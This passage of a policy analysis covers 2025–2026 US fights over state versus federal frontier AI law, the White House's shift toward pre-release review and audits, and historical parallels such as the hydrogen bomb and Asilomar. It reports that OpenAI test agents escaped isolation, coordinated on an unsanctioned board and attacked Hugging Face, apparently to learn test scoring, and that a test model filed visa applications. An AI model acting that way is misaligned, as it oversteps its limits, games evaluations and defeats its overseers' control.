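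Supporters of pre-emption could divide the opposition with a bill that protected children and musicians but overrode all other state AI laws. Such a bill might satisfy enough senators to pass, leaving frontier safety laws with the fewest defenders. The administration has since moved in this direction.

### The December order and where the dispute stands

After Republican leaders failed to attach pre-emption to a defence bill, Trump signed his order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order:

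- created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws;
- told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them;
- asked the communications and consumer protection regulators to consider national standards or policies that would override state laws;
- told advisers to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress that would spare laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

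Trump's stated goal was a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would sustain American dominance. His legislative framework of March 2026 added protections for creators but none against catastrophic risk.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, the National Law Review notes. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and almost no federal statutes cover frontier AI. The department could argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on trade between states, which the Constitution forbids. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

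Free-speech challenges may be a greater threat to these laws, because the laws compel companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 should be easier to defend, because safety test results are more factual than a company's opinion of what counts as hate speech, but a challenger could make the same argument against it.

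After the moratorium's defeat in Congress, the industry's main super PAC network was still campaigning in the 2026 midterms for a national law to override the states. A Congress led by Democrats would probably not pass a bare moratorium, but it might still override state laws, because some of the strongest arguments for federal control have come from Democrats.

### One national rule or many

In August 2024 two California Democrats in the House, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), called for a national rule in a letter opposing SB 1047. They had defended their state's privacy and clean air laws against pre-emption, but thought AI was different. If a state restricts the release of a model's weights, they argued, it cannot stop someone in another state from publishing them online, where Californians can download them. They added that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries, and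 that it also has the classified knowledge needed to judge weapons risks. The economic models of rivalry also support rules that bind every competitor.

The usual complaint about a patchwork of 50 state laws is weaker for frontier AI than for other uses of AI. Only a few large companies face the most extensive duties, and the two main state laws require the same documents. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will generally meet California's deadline too, except in emergencies, when both states allow only 24 hours. The complaint would be much stronger if states required different safety tests or set conflicting conditions for release.

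Advocates of state action mainly point to the absence of federal rules. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Anthropic accepted in its letter that national security risks might be best handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, the main federal commitments on frontier safety are still voluntary. States can also reach companies based elsewhere. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer cannot escape it just by moving its headquarters.

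A state that acts first also loses little if Congress later passes a good law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead if it is at least as strict. A national law built on the same principle would set a minimum and let states go further. Rules would be less uniform, but a weak federal law could not override stronger state ones. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state rules for a decade before Congress had agreed on any of its own.

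## How the White House changed course in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration opposed safety rules for AI and was trying to override the states that had passed them. By December it had a procedure for reviewing models before release, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Spring | Anthropic withholds its model Mythos from the public because of its hacking skill |
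| June 2 | Trump orders a voluntary review of models before release |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 28 | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for help with pacing |
| September 9 | A coalition asks Trump to publish the review framework |
| About September 12 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a slowdown, and other company heads back him |
| September 18 | Chatbot subscribers sue over the slowdown calls |
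| September 29 | Trump and six executives sign the Accord |
| October 15 | The White House task force adopts its charter |
| November 3 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| November 30 | Amodei proposes a law to pace frontier AI |
| December 3 | The White House publishes deadlines for safety teams and auditors |

### Cyber skills and the June order

Scientific American reported that Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding software weaknesses to be released. If defenders got access to such a model first, they could use it to repair those weaknesses before attackers exploited them.

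By May, White House officials were planning an order. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that both sides had until then treated government testing as the opposite of fast development. They thought the administration was moving, though inconsistently, towards the view that the United States could dominate AI by understanding it better. They suggested three possible reasons: officials may have come to take the cyber risk seriously, realised that the armed forces and companies would not adopt models they could not trust, or seen that research into how models work speeds up progress. An official could accept any of these and still care mainly about winning.

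The government was also short of cybersecurity staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the federal cybersecurity agency had lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, and was urging operators of critical infrastructure to plan for working offline.

Officials kept the framework for the June order's review confidential. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish it. The groups ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts, but wanted the standards and the procedure made public. They argued that if only the largest developers knew the rules, smaller laboratories would be at a disadvantage and the result could be "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation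 for its own benefit. They also said Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own laws.

The letter claims that the framework gives officials the power to deny the public access to a model. The order gives them no such power, but as long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials use early access to pressure developers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyber operations, about 1,200 agents that it believed it had isolated were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in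 a "warning shot".

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a different problem from Mythos. Anthropic had worried about what people might do with its model, but no person had told OpenAI's agents to attack. The June review measures a model's skill at cyber operations, which doesn't determine whether the model stays within the limits its developer sets. The break-in also happened during a test, so a review timed to a model's release might have come too late.

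On July 28, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. They did not say when the tools should be used to slow development. The signatories knew the technology firsthand, and many presumably stood to gain financially from rapid progress, which makes their concern more credible. The letter's influence is clearest in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which adopted its language.

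### The September calls and Trump's objection

Amodei told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* *sign that we need to slow down"* that the industry needed serious safeguards. His essay proposed three steps:

- companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees;
- democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together;
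- the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also backed it.

Trump objected that China would gain from an American slowdown. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) criticised him for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress was also in no hurry to regulate AI.

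Trump's adviser David Sacks said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). To discipline developers, he wanted to rely on product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from faulty products, rather than a system of government approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down voluntarily and stop asking for anything in return.

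The objection about China is strongest against a slowdown by the United States alone. It does not rule out joint measures, and later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Like Trump, he fears losing the lead, but he would use part of it to allow more time for safety work.

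### From the Accord to the December deadlines

About two weeks after these exchanges, Trump and the executives signed the Accord. Each side could accept it because it included the outside checks Amodei wanted, left responsibility with the developers as Sacks wanted, and did not limit the pace of research.

On October 4, Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan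 (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The charter, adopted on October 15, began a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The June order had covered only cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

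The Accord set no deadlines, but in December the task force agreed on some with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

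The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet all the December deadlines by assigning staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan.

### Amodei's proposed law

In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the head of Anthropic rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and that they now need to slow down enough to do this well. He proposes a law based on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes in more detail:

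- **Risk assessment:** a developer would assess every frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** agencies or licensed third parties would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
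- **A speed limit:** a developer would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** a qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The speed limit is meant to control recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better successor. If every generation needed help from the one before, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would allow at most six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26, so it would slow development only if progress became extraordinarily fast.

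Older models can keep working during the wait, so the delay to research is shorter than the wait. Suppose research would go 20% faster with a new model than with the old one. In 90 days the old model would achieve what the new one could in 75, a loss of 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 45 days. The rule therefore delays research most when self-improvement is strongest, which is when Amodei thinks the rule is most needed.

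Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders named no government role or means of enforcement. Brockman has been a major donor to the super PAC network that campaigns for light regulation.

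### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic does have an interest in the rules. Karpf points out that the company was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rich company could also afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor could.

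Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. A capability threshold would affect the most advanced developer first, and that is often Anthropic. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company seeking light, uniform rules would want to stop states from exceeding it. This seems to be a change from June, when Anthropic proposed that federal law override state rules on the safety functions it covered.

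Anthropic's conduct can support either side. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short 14-day wait partly to pressure from investors. A cynic would conclude that the company wants limits on its rivals more than on itself, but a company that sincerely feared a race would also hesitate to slow down alone and would ask for a law that bound everyone.

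Sacks also has interests, as a technology investor and an adviser to a president who wants light regulation. He prefers liability, which has the advantage that courts can punish harm without an agency having to predict it. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters. Federal agencies value a life at $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would cause a loss of $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in the spring, could pay at most a tenth of that before going bankrupt. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

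### Lawsuits for slowing down and for not stopping

The subscribers who sued on September 18 allege that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division entered an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported the suit that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit output, because customers then pay more or get less. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

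The president can already give companies some protection from antitrust law. Frazier and Rozenshtein explain that Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets him set up voluntary agreements for national defence. Companies that take part can cite their participation as a defence in an antitrust case. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the FTC chairman, that no approach less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose.

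On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against five developers to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

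Four of the companies therefore face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for continuing development. The request for a halt looks unlikely to succeed soon, because a judge would have to decide a very broad question to stop frontier development under a consumer protection law. Still, the suits give companies a practical reason to want clear rules from the government.

### Was the break-in a focusing event?

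Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden harm that draws attention to a problem and creates a chance to make policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments act when officials recognise a problem, somebody has already prepared a solution, and the politics are favourable. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event more narrowly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

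The June order came before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot explain it. The break-in was also not enough by itself to produce the Accord. In mid-September, at least six weeks after the attack, Sacks was still talking about panic and Trump was still resisting regulation.

The content of the Accord is better evidence that the break-in mattered. It requires companies to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The June order was about people using AI to attack computers and did not aim to stop models from hacking on their own. The link to the visa applications incident is more direct, since the task force acted soon after it. That incident apparently did little harm, but it involved a federal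 department, which may have made it harder for officials to ignore.

The break-in does not seem to have influenced the White House through public alarm, since poll results on the pace of AI hardly changed and few people in the August focus groups knew of it. In Birkland's terms, the break-in was at most a focusing event for officials and experts.

### Other explanations

The influence of national security agencies best explains the June order. The order dealt with cyber operations, gave the main decision to the NSA's director and led to a confidential process. The choice of the intelligence director to chair the task force suggests that this influence continued. Public records show which agencies received authority, but they do not show who argued for the change inside the White House.

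The approaching midterms may have affected the timing of the Accord, which came five weeks before the vote. But hardly any voters named AI as the country's main problem, so the electoral gain from a voluntary agreement was probably small. The administration also set the December deadlines after the election, which suggests the Accord was more than a campaign gesture, although Trump then had a new reason to act. Democrats will control Congress from January and are preparing AI legislation, and a working voluntary system would help him argue that a law is unnecessary.

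Company requests best explain the policy's form. In June, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Amodei asked for embedded evaluators in September, and the Accord then called for external audits. The White House did not adopt the companies' requests for legislation or pacing, so officials seem to have taken the least restrictive parts of what the companies proposed.

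The most likely explanation is that cyber capabilities and security officials prompted the June review, the incidents then widened the concern to include models' own behaviour, and the companies offered a remedy that Trump could accept without a new law. These causes came so close together that nobody can measure how much each contributed.

### A new goal or new means?

The Accord made control of AI systems a stated aim, but the administration has not given up dominance as a goal. Audits can serve that goal too, by making customers and generals more willing to use American models. Accepting a slower pace in exchange for more safety would be the clearest evidence that the White House's priorities had changed, and so far it has not done so.

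The next steps will give it several chances to do so.

| Next step | Would fit a change of means only | Would suggest a change of priorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors start work after December 31 | They report only to the company | They also report to the government, and the public sees the main findings |
| Companies set minimum standards by January 31 | Each company writes its own | The standards specify when a company must stop using a model |
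| The task force's 120 days end around February 12 | It recommends more voluntary steps | It recommends a legal power to delay models, or a joint slowdown under Section 708 |
| An auditor finds a serious failure | The company makes repairs while development continues | The White House asks for a delay even if a competitor would gain |
| Congress passes a frontier AI bill | Trump vetoes it | Trump signs a law that can slow American developers |

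A failed audit would be the most revealing of these, because officials would have to weigh a specific model against a specific danger. It could happen without anyone outside the company knowing, because the published deadlines don't require auditors to release their findings.

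## How governments chose goals for earlier dangerous technologies

Trump's objection that China would gain from an American slowdown resembles an argument that Harry Truman heard in 1949, when he was deciding whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman's advisers left one of the fullest records of a government considering a weapon that some of them thought endangered humanity. In later cases, governments weighed a danger against mostly economic or scientific benefits. For each case, this section covers the goal officials stated, how they judged the worst outcome, the pressure they faced and how the choice turned out.

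### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion in a form of hydrogen. They expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build it.

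Eight advisers met that October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight supported an all-out effort to build it. They warned that only exploding a bomb could show for certain that its design worked, and that it might not destroy more area per dollar than existing weapons. They also objected that adding cheap fuel could make it as large as engineers liked, so its main use would be to kill civilians in vast numbers.

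In the same report, the advisers also asked for more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. They thought the country could do without the Super because its atomic bombs were an adequate substitute.

Six of the advisers wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test.

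The AEC's five commissioners then split three to two against the bomb. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). The two dissenters wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, one of the majority, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

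The commissioners also warned that perhaps ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere dangerously. Just over two weeks later, Lewis Strauss (1949), one of the dissenting commissioners, reported in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that new studies put the number at many hundreds. The correction was important regardless of his dissent, because the worst-case estimate had changed enormously while officials were still deciding.

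### If the rival will build it anyway

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote Truman a long rebuttal. He pointed out that the advisers called the Super uniquely terrible but also said it would add little to American strength. By his figures, one large Super could destroy 1,000 square miles, the same area as 143 atomic bombs.

Galison and Bernstein's history of the decision describes a different calculation by Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers. He thought about 30 atomic bombs could replace one Super against any realistic target. Making one Super would use materials and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that a Super would destroy only two to three times as much area as atomic bombs for the same cost. Much of the disagreement was about targets, and McMahon conceded that even Moscow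 covered only about 120 square miles.

McMahon mainly argued that if the Soviet Union got the Super first, catastrophe was "all but certain", but if the United States did, there was a chance of survival. Two days later, in *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and said American restraint would not stop others from building the bomb. They judged that military considerations "decisively" outweighed the moral objections.

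Even if a rival will build a weapon anyway, building it too may not make a country safer. The Joint Chiefs also needed to show that atomic bombs would not deter a Soviet Union armed with hydrogen bombs. McMahon thought atomic bombs might not be enough, because a few hydrogen bombs could destroy so much that the United States could not inflict equal damage in return. The advisers thought atomic bombs would be enough. Neither side estimated how likely a nuclear war was with or without the new bomb.

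Strauss wanted the United States to be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and most of the advisers wanted it never to build a Super. Both positions were in effect constraints, so a better estimate of the danger would have changed little under either.

### Truman's decision

The debate was secret until a senator mentioned the bomb on television in November. Truman then barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. He asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson for a recommendation. Acheson had the deciding vote. He was already under attack for "losing" China to communism, and he did not see how an American example could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm.

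The three men met twice. On January 31, 1950, they recommended going ahead. Lilienthal agreed reluctantly, and Johnson was worried about pressure from Congress. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his concern about public and congressional opinion, and his trust in Acheson.

A Gallup poll from that week found 73% in favour of the bomb and 18% against. About half also wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. As in the AI surveys, many people wanted both strength and restraint. Truman could skip negotiations and still cite public support for the bomb.

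*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) gave national defence as the goal and said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, but no such plan followed. In a letter to Lilienthal, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the bomb was feasible, which sounded like a limited first step.

On the same day, Truman ordered the review of the country's objectives in peace and war that became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The officials who proposed the review had asked whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions. In practice it did. Truman secretly approved preparations for production on March 10, before the review was finished and before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. He hurried partly because of the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at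 Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

### Would restraint have worked?

The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, used these dates to work out what the United States would have risked by holding back. He assumed that the Soviets would have gone ahead anyway.

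| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | Before the Soviet bomb | 1957 or 1958 |

In both of York's scenarios, a smaller Soviet fusion test in August 1953 alerts the United States, which then starts a crash programme with better computers and more knowledge than it had in 1950. In the meantime, it has a large stock of atomic bombs. York therefore thought waiting would have been safe. He thought the delay had much less than an even chance of leading to a lasting ban, but that this chance was worth a small risk.

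Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, believed that Moscow would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity and tried to take advantage of it (EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*). His view is strong evidence against the advisers' hope of setting an example. It weakens York's argument much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would press on.

The case York considered most probable is weaker. He thought the 1952 American test had helped the Soviets, perhaps through analysis of its fallout, but Soviet weapon designers later wrote that they had learned nothing useful from the fallout. They did learn from the test that a very large fusion explosion was possible.

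Nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. McMahon had dismissed it as a "mere paper pledge" and doubted that distant instruments could identify a fusion explosion. Fermi and Rabi seem to have been right about detection, since the Americans recognised the 1953 Soviet test as partly thermonuclear. But this does not show whether Stalin would have made such a pledge or kept it.

No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, but that is weak evidence of how large the risk was. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, after a hearing in which a government lawyer questioned him about the advice he had signed in 1949 (Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*). That gave later advisers a reason to be careful about recommending restraint.

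### Civil nuclear power: promoter and regulator in one

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter".

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a study estimating that a major reactor accident could, in the worst case, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, though it considered such an accident very unlikely. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. That year, Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case property damage. The limit protected investors from larger claims but left people living near a reactor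 at risk of uncompensated losses. The AEC updated the study in the mid-1960s and got much worse figures, but did not release the update until 1973.

By then critics, including some of the AEC's own safety researchers, were arguing that promotion had weakened regulation. Hearings on emergency cooling systems had exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to another agency. The oil crisis gave Congress and the president another reason for the split, because they wanted a single agency for energy research.

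On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on health. But about 140,000 people left the area, and support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to CBS News polls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing and then required changes to equipment and training across the industry.

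Construction was already declining before the accident because costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. The accident made the decline harder to reverse, and stricter rules raised the cost of plants already under construction.

Separating the two jobs removed a conflict of interest but didn't settle how to balance the two goals. The NRC was responsible for harm from reactors but not for harm from the coal plants that ran in their place, and its 1986 safety goals limited only the risk from reactors. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. A government that sets up an AI regulator will also have to decide how the agency should weigh benefits against risks, because an agency that counts only accidents has little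 reason to approve anything.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists started

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

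About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Their goal was to continue the research safely, and they matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants opposed the most dangerous experiments for the time being. They largely left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes out of their discussions.

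The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were mandatory for researchers who received NIH money but voluntary for companies.

That summer, Harvard's plan for a higher-security laboratory caused a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings, and the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. A board of residents who did no such research then spent months questioning experts on both sides. In early 1977 it recommended allowing the work with a few safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the council agreed. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and clear local rules may have helped attract the industry.

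Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Meanwhile, the evidence became more reassuring. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the modified bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. In 1982, regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

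No known epidemic has come from this research. The pause did little harm because it was short and the precautions were easy to loosen. The pause also depended on what Gans calls lab learning, since scientists could test the feared harm in a sealed room. Such testing would be harder with an AI system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Modified crops in Europe

The EU wanted both a single market for genetically modified crops and a high level of protection for health and the environment. It had approved several crops by 1998, when approvals stopped, though no law required the freeze. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain.

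The feared outcomes of modified crops included new allergies and genes spreading irreversibly to wild plants. Ministers did not estimate the probability of these outcomes. They also faced a public that had recently lost faith in official assurances. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, before admitting in 1996 that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people. Modified crops were unrelated to the disease, but they arrived in European shops at about the same time, and supermarkets soon began to remove them.

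European shoppers had little to lose from the freeze, because most of the new crops made farming easier rather than food better, and ordinary maize and soya were cheap. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU adopted its labelling rules that year and approved an imported sweetcorn in May 2004. In 2006 a trade panel found that the freeze had caused undue delay.

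The end of the freeze did not lead to widespread cultivation. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to opt out of growing approved crops, and more than half have done so. A 2010 European Commission summary of 130 research projects found that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. The evidence had become more reassuring, as it had with recombinant DNA. This time, however, governments hardly relaxed the rules, and national politicians had little to gain from reopening the question.

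### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Americans bought fewer spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

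In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Their stated goal was to protect health and the environment from ozone loss. They acted as a precaution, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they had much more evidence than European ministers had about genetically modified crops.

The US Environmental Protection Agency compared the protocol's costs and benefits for Americans, and Sunstein later used the agency's figures to contrast the protocol with climate treaties.

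| American policy | Benefits | Costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join the protocol with other countries | $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |
| Make the same cuts alone | $1.4 trillion | $21 billion |

Most of the projected benefits came from avoiding skin cancer deaths, more than five million by 2165. Even if officials' estimates had been wrong by a factor of 50, the protocol's benefits would still have exceeded its costs. Restraint was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined, which removed the usual fear of helping a rival. Some of Ronald Reagan's officials still resisted, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

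DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation but supported international limits from 1986. It expected to be able to sell substitutes, and a global rule would bind its foreign competitors too. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members helped pay for poorer ones to switch. Governments later extended the initial cuts to a nearly complete phase-out. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

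### Research on enhanced pathogens

In 2011 two research teams showed they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and cause one. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

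Estimates of how likely the worst outcome was differed even more than those for AI. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, estimated that it would cause a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. An official risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages mostly compared experiments with one another, because the absolute risks were so uncertain.

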